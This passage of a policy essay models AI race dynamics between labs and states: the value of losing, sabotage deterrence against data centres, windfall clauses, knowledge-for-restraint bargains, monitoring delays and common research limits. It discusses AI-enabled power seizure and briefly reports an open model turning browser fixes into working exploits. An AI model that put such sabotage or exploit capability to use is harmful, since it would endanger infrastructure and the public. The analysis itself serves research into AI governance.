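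Solving alignment also changes the value of losing, because a rival's victory no longer risks disaster and the rival's AI reliably does what the rival wants. Let L be the value to the loser of a rival's safe success, on a scale where its own success is worth 100 and a disaster 0. With an enmity of e, L equals 100 × (1 − e). If the rival's system had a probability q of causing a disaster, losing was worth (1 − q)L before the solution and is worth L after it. If L is positive, the solution makes losing less bad. If L is negative, the loser would prefer a disaster to the rival's safe success, so the solution makes losing worse.

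People have taken both views of their enemies. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry that officials in an AI race could reason as in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which taken literally makes L negative. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) quote the opposite view from Arthur Compton, the physicist whom Oppenheimer consulted about igniting the atmosphere. Compton thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, so for him L was positive even if the Nazis won.

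A competitor's reason to race is the gap between winning and losing. Before the solution, the gap is 100(1 − p) − (1 − q)L, and afterwards it is 100 − L. The gap therefore grows if

100p > qL.

If a competitor thinks its own system is as dangerous as its rival's, p equals q, and the gap grows whenever winning is better than losing. The gap shrinks only if the competitor thinks the rival's system is more dangerous than its own and L is high enough.

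To estimate how much competitors would spend because of the gap, suppose that each of two competitors wins with a probability equal to its share of their total spending. If both spend x, one more unit raises a competitor's chance of winning by about 1/(4x). That increase is worth the gap divided by 4x, so spending more is worthwhile only until x reaches a quarter of the gap.

| Danger of own system before | Danger of rival's system before | Value of rival's safe success (L) | Spending before | Spending after |
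|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 60 | 8 | 10 |
| 20% | 20% | 0 | 20 | 25 |
| 20% | 20% | −50 | 30 | 37.5 |
| 5% | 50% | 60 | 16.3 | 10 |
| 5% | 50% | 0 | 23.8 | 25 |

In the last two rows, each competitor believes that it is the careful one, much as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause. Solving alignment reduces racing most between competitors that distrust each other's safety work but could accept each other's aims.

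### When losing is worth something

If the alignment method reduces performance, L also affects whether competitors use it, as enmity did in the game between two states. The table compares the original two-lab game (20 percent danger, 80 percent odds) with a version in which a rival's safe success is worth 60 to the loser.

| Choices | Payoffs if L = 0 | Payoffs if L = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Both align | 50 each | 80 each |
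| One skips | Skipper 64, other 20 | Skipper 76, other 58.4 |
| Both skip | 40 each | 64 each |

When L is 60, a lab that expects its rival to align gets 80 by aligning and 76 by skipping alignment, so it is stable for both labs to align. It is also stable for both to skip, because a lab that aligned alone would see its payoff fall from 64 to 58.4. When L is 0, both labs skip, as before.

Solving alignment could also change L. A government might give a trusted system control of weapons it would never have given to an unreliable one, and others would then fear its victory more. If that lowered L from 60 to 0, two labs that would have used the alignment method would both leave it out.

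### The case for a fiercer race

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival keeps control of it. On this view L is close to 0, so a state would have almost as much reason to fear defeat if alignment were solved, and the prize would be certain.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage a state could win. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it subdue its adversaries without neutralizing their nuclear weapons, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also neutralize those weapons, perhaps by locating every hidden submarine and mobile launcher or by shooting down every missile. The rest of the world would then be at the winner's mercy, possibly permanently.

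Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a state might reason about such a prize. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It decides to build anyway because, if it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China builds one, which it considers as bad as losing control. They use the example to show that a rational state might gamble with humanity's survival, but it also shows how solving alignment could strengthen the incentive to build. The 10 percent risk would fall to zero. If the United States considered a controlled Chinese system as bad as an uncontrolled one, the 20 percent risk would remain, and the advantage of building would double from 10 to 20 percentage points.

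A state that expects to lose could also attack the leader's project before it is finished. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Katzke and Futerman think a state might expect that a limited cyberattack or conventional strike on data centres or chip factories would not escalate. They cite a war game about superintelligence in which states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

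Solving alignment can make such an attack either less or more likely. Suppose a state that is behind values a standoff, in which nobody has superintelligence, at 50, and values the leader finishing with a safe system at L. Attacking the leader's data centres has a 70 percent chance of bringing about the standoff and a 30 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, which is worth 0, so attacking is worth 35. Without an attack, the leader is sure to finish. If its system has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster, also worth 0, then waiting is worth half of L, and the state attacks if L is below 70. If the system is safe, waiting is worth all of L, and the state attacks only if L is below 35.

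But the leader may have been hesitating because it feared its own system, and that hesitation would have protected it from attack. If there was only a one in four chance that the leader would go ahead, waiting was worth at least 37.5 to a rival with any positive L, so the rival would not have attacked. Once alignment is solved, the leader is certain to go ahead, and the rival attacks if L is below 35.

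### The case for a calmer race

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that any state that solves alignment has an incentive to share the solution, because no state gains from a rival losing control of superintelligence. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

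Warhead locks are an encouraging but imperfect precedent for sharing alignment methods. A lock makes a warhead safer without making it more powerful, whereas an alignment method could make a rival's AI more useful as well as safer. A state that mainly feared the rival's accidents would share such a method readily, but it would be less willing if it feared what the rival would do with a working system.

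Leads in AI are also short, so a competitor that loses one round may win the next. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long models that anyone can download take to reach the scores of earlier proprietary models. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from a research institute, estimates the lag at six to seven months for hacking and about seven months for visual reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for. The newsletter Interconnects estimates that the gap has held steady at about six months.

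The leading American companies were closer still in the spring. On Epoch AI's capability index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. The best open models trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points on the index, which corresponded to four months, or about 2 points a month. At that rate, first and fourth place were about six weeks apart, and the margins of error overlapped.

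These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so they would miss a better model that a company kept to itself. Followers may also struggle to keep up as computing needs grow. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

The gains might also be large enough to share. If AI made one country's economy a hundred times larger and its rival's ten times larger, the rival would still be far richer than any country today. Seth Herd, a writer on AI alignment, thinks any call for the United States to race should come with a promise to use the result to benefit the whole world. He argues that other countries would then have less need to race, but that they would have little choice if the United States had hostile intentions.

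Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that states could agree not to race to superintelligence at all. They describe this as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. In their illustrative numbers, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table reverses the 2 and the 0, which does not fit their definition.) A state that thinks the other will hold back with probability c expects 10c from holding back and 2c + (1 − c) from racing. Holding back is better if c is above one ninth, so even rough inspections could give each side enough confidence.

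But their case rests on three dangers of racing: war, loss of control, and the concentration of power inside the winning country. Solving alignment removes the danger of losing control. If the payoff from racing alone then rose from 2 to 8, a state would need to be at least 33 percent confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If the payoff rose above 10, each state would race whatever it expected its rival to do, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Restraint between states that no longer fear misalignment therefore depends on how much they fear war and how much they think a lone winner would gain.

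### Can a lead be made decisive?

Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The technology has to bring a sudden leap in military power, because rivals can keep up with gradual progress or interfere with it. It also has to stop a nuclear power from credibly threatening to retaliate.

Whether a three-month lead is long enough for either depends on the pace of progress. Hendrycks and colleagues consider AI systems that do AI research ten times as fast as people do now, which would compress a decade of progress into a year. If the leader reached that stage 93 days before its rival, it would gain about two and a half years of progress at the old rate before the rival sped up too. The difference in ability would then be much larger, even though the lag was still 93 days.

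The leader would also have to put its better software to practical use before the rival caught up. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves note that building a missile defence may depend on a country's existing factories, and that Britain introduced the first tanks in the First World War but Germany used them more systematically in the Second. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports the political scientist James Fearon's doubt that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that nuclear powers would take to protect their weapons. The paper presents this as less certain, because people may be no better at predicting what a superintelligence could do than gorillas are at predicting how humans might defeat them.

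The lag between competitors is the easiest evidence to track, but a steady lag in months isn't reassuring if progress is speeding up, because the same lag then represents a larger gap in capability. A better measure would be what the leader can do that its rivals can't, and for how long. If companies with a three-month lead began to design working hardware that followers couldn't match or counter for years, the case for a decisive advantage would be much stronger. If each advance kept spreading within months and factories remained the bottleneck, a race would look more like ordinary competition.

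Espionage could shorten any lead. Katzke and Futerman see a dilemma for a country that wants a monopoly. If spies can steal its models, its rivals keep up, but if the models are secure, the rivals may see no way to stay safe except to attack.

### Which way would enmity move?

The optimists assume that competitors care mainly about their own gains, while the pessimists assume that they care mainly about who ends up stronger. A country that became ten times richer could still feel less secure if its rival became a hundred times richer, since the rival could spend the difference on weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that states have to protect their relative power because nobody else will keep them safe. For such states, larger gains from AI would not raise L much.

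Stated intentions also affect L. Katzke and Futerman point out that Amodei called in a 2024 essay for democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority", leading to an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so Chinese and Russian officials who took the essay as American policy would have reason to expect very little from an American victory.

Governments' behaviour so far suggests lower enmity than this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds it far from clear that China is racing to superintelligence. It also notes that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which a country would be unlikely to do if it expected a Chinese victory to be as bad as a disaster. But the paper warns that talk of a race could draw China into one.

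Enmity between rivals would be easier to judge once the leader had a working alignment method. If the leader promptly shared the method with a rival, that would be strong evidence that it feared accidents more than the rival's aims. Classifying the method while putting aligned systems in charge of weapons would suggest that it feared the rival's aims more. Promises to share the economic gains would be more credible if they took effect before anyone knew who had won.

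The number of competitors matters too, because an aligned system obeys whoever controls it. Suppose each government or company with a powerful aligned system has a 2 percent chance each year of trying to seize power with it. The chance that none tries in ten years is 67 percent if there are two of them and 2 percent if there are twenty. Alignment methods that spread to everybody reduce accidents, but they also give more governments and companies systems that obey them.

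### Would deterrence hold?

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to restrain a race for dominance. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival close to a monopoly could spy on it, then secretly degrade its training runs, then openly attack the cooling or power supply of its data centres, and as a last resort fire missiles at the data centres. Knowing this, no state would try for a monopoly. The result could be a standoff that postpones superintelligence.

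The threat could remain even if alignment were solved, because it doesn't depend on misalignment. It does depend on L, the value a state places on a rival's safe success. In the earlier example, an attack was worth 35, so a state with an L of 20 would have reason to carry out its threat, but one with an L of 60 would not. Deterrence would be most credible between bitter enemies, but trying to enforce it there would also be most likely to end in war.

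*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives several reasons to doubt that states would attack a rival's AI project. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a project, and it is hard to imagine a war against a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a state might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Solving alignment could also make an attack harder to justify to other countries, because the attacker could no longer claim to be protecting everyone from an AI that might escape control.

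Much depends on how easy sabotage remains, and followers have at least some of the tools for it. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open model from China's Z.ai, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each. Disabling a well-guarded training run would be much harder, but the result shows that a model several months behind the leaders can help an attacker.

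If leaders learned to protect their projects from hackers and spies, a rival could threaten them only with missiles. *Against racing to AGI* argues that this would be dangerously unstable, because a state could respond only by doing nothing or starting a war. Hendrycks and colleagues think full protection is impractical. They estimate that building the largest data centres underground would take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones and push total spending into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and that insiders could still sabotage them.

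Hendrycks and colleagues also say the standoff would be more stable if each side knew which actions would provoke which response, built its largest data centres far from cities, and allowed inspections that distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary AI services. It would be a good sign for deterrence if the United States and China agreed on such inspections, or if one side discovered sabotage and responded by slowing its project. Retaliation, or a rush to finish before the next attack, would suggest that deterrence was failing.

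## Measures that weaken the incentive to skip

Threatening to sabotage a rival's data centres is a dangerous way to restrain it. Governments and companies could instead make alignment cheaper, narrow the gap between winning and losing, help competitors find out what the others are doing, or limit their freedom to choose. The two-lab game gives a rough idea of how large such changes would have to be. In the version where a lab that skips alignment wins 80 percent of the time, any one of these would be enough by itself:

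| Measure | Enough if each lab expects the other to align | Enough whatever the other lab does |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the alignment tax, now 75 percent of performance | to below 40 percent | to below 33 percent |
| Fine a lab for skipping, or pay it for aligning (prize = 100) | more than 14 | more than 20 |
| Make the winner give the loser part of the prize | more than 32 percent | more than 46 percent |

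A fine for skipping alignment deters a lab just as a greater danger of disaster would, but without endangering anyone. Fines require an authority that can tell whether a lab skipped alignment and can make the lab pay. States have no such authority above them.

### Cheaper alignment

A government could give labs enough computing power to make up for the alignment tax. If performance rises in proportion to computing power, a lab that loses 18 percent of its performance by aligning needs 22 percent more computing power to recover it. If performance rises only with the square root of computing power, the lab needs 49 percent more. With a tax of 75 percent, the lab would need four times as much computing power in the first case and sixteen times as much in the second, so this subsidy works best when the tax is small.

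The lab might also spend the extra computing power on speed. Jensen and colleagues model developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance, p, and safety, s, where s is the odds that a developer avoids a disaster. If X is the computing power that it spends on each,

p = B × X_p^β and s = A × X_s^α / p^θ.

A and B measure how efficiently the developer produces safety and performance, and α and β measure how quickly each grows with spending. The exponent θ represents the alignment tax, because a high θ means extra performance makes safety much harder to achieve.

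Doubling both kinds of spending multiplies the odds of safety by 2 to the power α − θβ. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the odds start at 4 to 1, a 20 percent risk of disaster. Doubling the spending raises the risk to 26 percent if θ is 2, but lowers it to 17 percent if θ is 0.5. When θ is greater than α/β, cheaper computing power therefore makes a race between identical developers more dangerous, and a tax on chips would make it safer. Jensen and colleagues found far less research on how safety improves with computing power than on how performance does, so it is hard to say which case applies.

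The model supports subsidising the more careful developer only in some cases. Suppose two developers are equally good at safety, but one overestimates how easy it is. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the overconfident developer's error is large enough, subsidising its careful rival improves safety more than giving the overconfident developer the same subsidy. If the error is moderate, subsidising the overconfident developer can be better.

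Subsidising the less careful developer is also often better when one developer would lose more from a disaster than the other. If the developer with more to lose gets cheap computing power, its rival cuts corners to keep up. Giving the computing power to the rival, which is more likely to cut corners, eases that pressure, and the careful developer still keeps most of its precautions.

A very large subsidy to a single developer avoids these complications. Once nobody else can compete, the favoured developer can afford to spend heavily on safety. (Jensen and colleagues warn that this may fail if developers value performance for its own sake. They checked all these results on many sets of numbers but did not prove them.)

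The government would, however, be creating a monopoly, and it might pick the wrong company. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying a milder arrangement in which a developer gets cheaper computing power for committing to a certain level of safety. Somebody would again have to check that level. A government could avoid the need for checking by paying for alignment research and giving away the finished methods, which a lab can't easily divert to speed. Free methods would also lower the tax for small companies and foreign rivals.

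### Sharing the prize

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause" in 2020. Companies that sign it promise to donate a large part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. Bova and colleagues add such a promise to the "Racing to the Precipice" model. The winner donates a share τ of the prize, and every company gets some satisfaction from the donations, whoever makes them. Let f be how bad a company finds it that the money goes to those causes, from 0 (as good as keeping it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause then multiplies enmity by

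(1 − τ)/(1 − τf).

If two companies know each other's capabilities, with μ = 2 and an enmity of 0.5, the average risk of disaster is 23 percent without a donation clause. If f is 0.3, a promise to donate half the prize lowers enmity to 0.29 and the risk to 14 percent. A promise to donate the whole prize reduces both to zero.

The companies gain too. Each expects a payoff of 0.58 without the clause, 0.62 if the winner donates half and 0.70 if it donates everything, because they value a safe prize that goes to good causes more than a risky one they might lose. They would accept the full donation if f is below about 0.42. In a more dangerous race, with μ = 1 and full enmity, they would accept it for f up to 0.83.

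In most cases in the model, a company that supports the clause while the race is open has no reason to change its mind once it is ahead. Suppose the leader's margin is so small that it would take only half the full precautions, leaving it with an expected payoff of 0.5. If f is 0.3 and both companies promise to donate 59 percent of the prize, the leader could take full precautions and still win, and its payoff would rise to 0.82.

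But the leader has a much stronger reason to break its promise after it has won. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that a company with a windfall of this size might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Bova and colleagues reply that companies stand to gain so much from the clause that they have a powerful incentive to find credible ways to commit, but this incentive doesn't give them a way to make a binding promise. Companies could swap shares before anyone has won, so that they would share the profits automatically, though competition authorities might object.

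Bova and colleagues let the clause take effect only if every competitor joins, so that companies don't wait for others to sign first. Signing early then carries no risk, but a single company can block the agreement by refusing. They leave open how a clause would work across borders. It would be harder to apply to states, because the model assumes that the winner can divide the prize, and a state can't give away part of its military dominance.

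### Knowledge in exchange for restraint

A leading state could instead offer its rival technology in return for not skipping alignment. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) takes this idea from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building bombs.

In one model, two states do research that brings immediate benefits but sometimes causes failures that harm both. At some unknown point, one more discovery will turn out to be transformative AI, and whichever state makes it wins the race. The states can agree that the trailing state will stop its research and that the leader, whenever it makes a discovery, will give the trailing state an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the agreement, the sharing ends and the race resumes.

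Such a bargain can require a gap that is neither too small nor too large. In one of the paper's examples, the trailing state must be exactly two discoveries behind. A state one behind would rather try to win, and if it is three or more behind, the leader doesn't fear it enough to keep sharing. When Stafford and Trager reduce the harm from losing the race in this example to a quarter, the bargain fails at every gap, because the leader no longer has enough reason to prevent a race. A windfall clause also reduces the harm from losing, so the two measures could undermine each other.

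If a leading state wants a trailing state to stop racing, sharing knowledge sometimes works better than paying cash. With cash, the trailing state falls further behind every year, until it is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. A state that foresees this may refuse the deal at the start. Shared knowledge keeps it close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the deal.

The trailing state could cheat by secretly continuing its research, and the leader could cheat by hiding its best discoveries. Stafford and Trager find that some bargains hold even when one side can't observe the other at all. For example, the leader can hand over one discovery at fixed intervals, whether or not it has made a new one. A trailing state that already gets free technology may not find secret research worthwhile, especially if a failure would expose it. Stafford and Trager add that large-scale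 cheating would require hiring and purchases that are hard to hide.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons is a historical example of such a measure. In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a large increase in the number of nuclear powers. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The first draft of the treaty, by the United States and the Soviet Union, banned the spread of the weapons, and countries without them objected that they would get nothing in return. The final version of 1968 guaranteed these countries access to peaceful nuclear technology.

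Critics say that civilian nuclear help spreads the knowledge needed for a bomb. Some studies find that countries that received such help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, and India, a recipient, tested a nuclear explosive in 1974. But one of those studies also finds that countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme, and after India's test most suppliers demanded that recipients join. The treaty's success is still hard to attribute to its offer of civilian help, because many countries also relied on an ally's nuclear protection.

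This trade may be harder to make for AI. A country can run a nuclear power station without coming close to a bomb, but a shared advance in general-purpose AI is also a step towards the system that the agreement forbids. The trailing state must also be willing to give up the race, and China may refuse because it is only months behind the leading American companies.

### Finding out whether a rival has stopped

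In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study how quickly firms must notice each other's restraint. Each of two firms can stop advancing for good, but its rival learns of this only after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses profits to its rival and still faces the danger from the rival's progress. If the average delay is too long, neither firm gains by stopping first, and in one possible equilibrium both race until disaster strikes.

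In the paper's main example, if its unit of time is a year, endless racing is an equilibrium only if the average delay exceeds 15 years. The example assumes that a firm's own progress raises its profits by 50 percent a year and its rival's progress lowers them by 25 percent. It also assumes that firms discount future profits at 10 percent a year and that racing causes an average of one disaster a year. When the danger is this high, even poor monitoring would make it worthwhile to stop first, provided each firm knows the other is rational.

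Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm might face a rival that will never stop, whatever it sees. The firms can still try to stop together on an agreed date, but each is tempted to keep going a little longer to see whether the other has really stopped. Fast detection strengthens this temptation because it shortens the wait for proof. If detection is faster still, a firm is willing to stop first, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow.

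In the main example, this matters when a firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational:

| Average delay before a firm notices that its rival has stopped | What can happen if a firm gives its rival an 8 percent chance of being rational |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 years | Rational firms may stop at once or never stop |
| Between 7 months and 2.3 years | No firm ever stops |
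| Less than 7 months | Rational firms can stop, and it isn't stable for both to race forever with certainty |

Few company leaders are likely to distrust their rivals this much. If each firm thinks its rival has an even chance of being rational, faster detection only helps. The chance that two rational firms race forever is then at most 19 percent with an average delay of four years, and below 1 percent with a delay of six months. For a less dangerous technology, faster detection can do harm at more ordinary levels of trust. If the danger is 55 percent a year and the rival has a 55 percent chance of being rational, the paper's formulas imply that cutting the average delay from four years to three would rule out stopping, while cutting it to two would make stopping possible again.

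The longer a firm can hide its newest models, the more tempting secret racing becomes, so an agreement should introduce monitoring that is fast enough from the beginning instead of improving it gradually. Companies and states may reject inspections that could reveal their secrets. If alignment were solved, both sides might let an AI system they trusted examine each other's work and report only whether it broke the rules, but each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the system.

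Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a firm that stops can never restart. If it could, the threat of resuming might prolong a race or persuade both firms to stop earlier. A real pause in training is easy to reverse, so the exact delays in the example are a poor guide to how quickly inspectors must work.

### One limit for every lab

A government could set the same limit on capability research for every lab instead of relying on trust. Gan compares this limit with a race by calculating how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe) before a lab accepts the delay.

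With three labs, a racing lab accepts a one-month delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. The delay of its profits accounts for 0.0025 of this, the hazard externality for 0.005, and the contest for the prize for the other 0.075. If a rule delays all the labs equally, no lab loses ground in the contest, and the labs together bear the whole hazard to their stakes. A reduction of 0.0025 is then enough to justify the month, so far more delay is in the labs' joint interest than a racing lab would accept on its own.

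| Policy | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The labs race | 50% | 75% |
| One lab alone adopts the limit that is best for all three | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for the others | 57% |
| Every lab spends 25% on safety instead of 5% | 75% | 53.6% |
| A common limit that delays the labs by at most a year | 7.7% | 47% |
| The common limit that is best for all three | 0.06% | 5.8% |

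The common limit stretches the critical period from 18 to 69 months by almost ending capability research. One lab that adopts it alone achieves only 27 percent of the reduction in risk, partly because its rivals slow down much less. Requiring more safety work also achieves less than it might, because the labs then move as much of their remaining computing power as they can into capability research. If labs had to obey both rules, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1 percent.

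These results depend on the assumed length and danger of the period. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the common limit lowers that chance to 3.8 percent, which is still a large reduction. But the contest for the prize then accounts for less of the racing than the hazard externality does, when the effect of removing each is averaged over both orders of removal.

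Gan can't fit the model for some inputs, because no value of a head start would make racing labs devote half their computing power to capability research. This happens if the dangerous period would last less than about 13 months at full speed. Rushing through such a short period reduces the time labs are exposed to the danger, so a lab does better by either racing at full speed or almost stopping. Gan also can't fit the model if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, because labs would then devote more than half their computing power to capability research even without a contest.

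The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period range from 9 to 18 months, so part of that range is too short for the model to fit. If Gan keeps the value of a head start from the 18-month case and shortens the period to 9 months, the labs race as fast as they can and the chance of catastrophe is 77 percent, which the common limit would lower to 10 percent. The case for a common limit therefore doesn't depend on the fit, although the exact figures do.

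Competition from foreign rivals is a serious objection to a limit. The best limit in the main case adds 51 months, several times the American lead over China. A government could choose a limit that adds at most a year, but this would leave the chance of catastrophe at 47 percent and might still use up the whole lead. A longer delay would need an agreement with China and good monitoring, since a lab that secretly exceeds the limit improves its chance of winning.

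In Gan's model, the common limit would be unnecessary if every lab published its capability findings at once. No lab could get ahead, and all of them would choose to slow to the same pace as under the limit. But labs would be tempted to keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

A common limit could also protect the companies that are already ahead, because equal delays preserve existing leads and the leaders may help write the rules. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other leading companies met officials at the White House to discuss regulating frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller companies are discontented. A limit could exempt labs that use little computing power, which would let them catch up with the leaders. Gan adds that competition law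 should treat a shared limit on research differently from an agreement on prices or output, though the model doesn't prove that an exemption would be harmless.

### What the White House Accord changes

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text that six companies signed on 29 September 2026, asks each of them for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment
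- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

Basu reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". It sets no penalties and no limit on speed, and does not require companies to publish their audit results. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

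Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much by speeding up as it would without the accord. That follows from the model, but the model fixes the share of computing power that labs spend on safety, so it can't show whether the accord will stop them from skipping alignment.

In the two-lab game, there is a narrow range of alignment taxes at which each lab does best by copying the other. Within that range, outside auditors could give both labs the confidence to align, provided that each learns what the auditors found at the other. If a lab that skips alignment wins 80 percent of the time, this information would not change either lab's decision, because skipping is the better choice whatever the other lab does. The auditors would then need the power to trigger either a fine or at least a 22 percent chance that the authorities would block the system.

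Later laws could add such penalties and extend the audits to companies that didn't sign. But each lab could still choose its own speed, and the rules would not bind labs in China.
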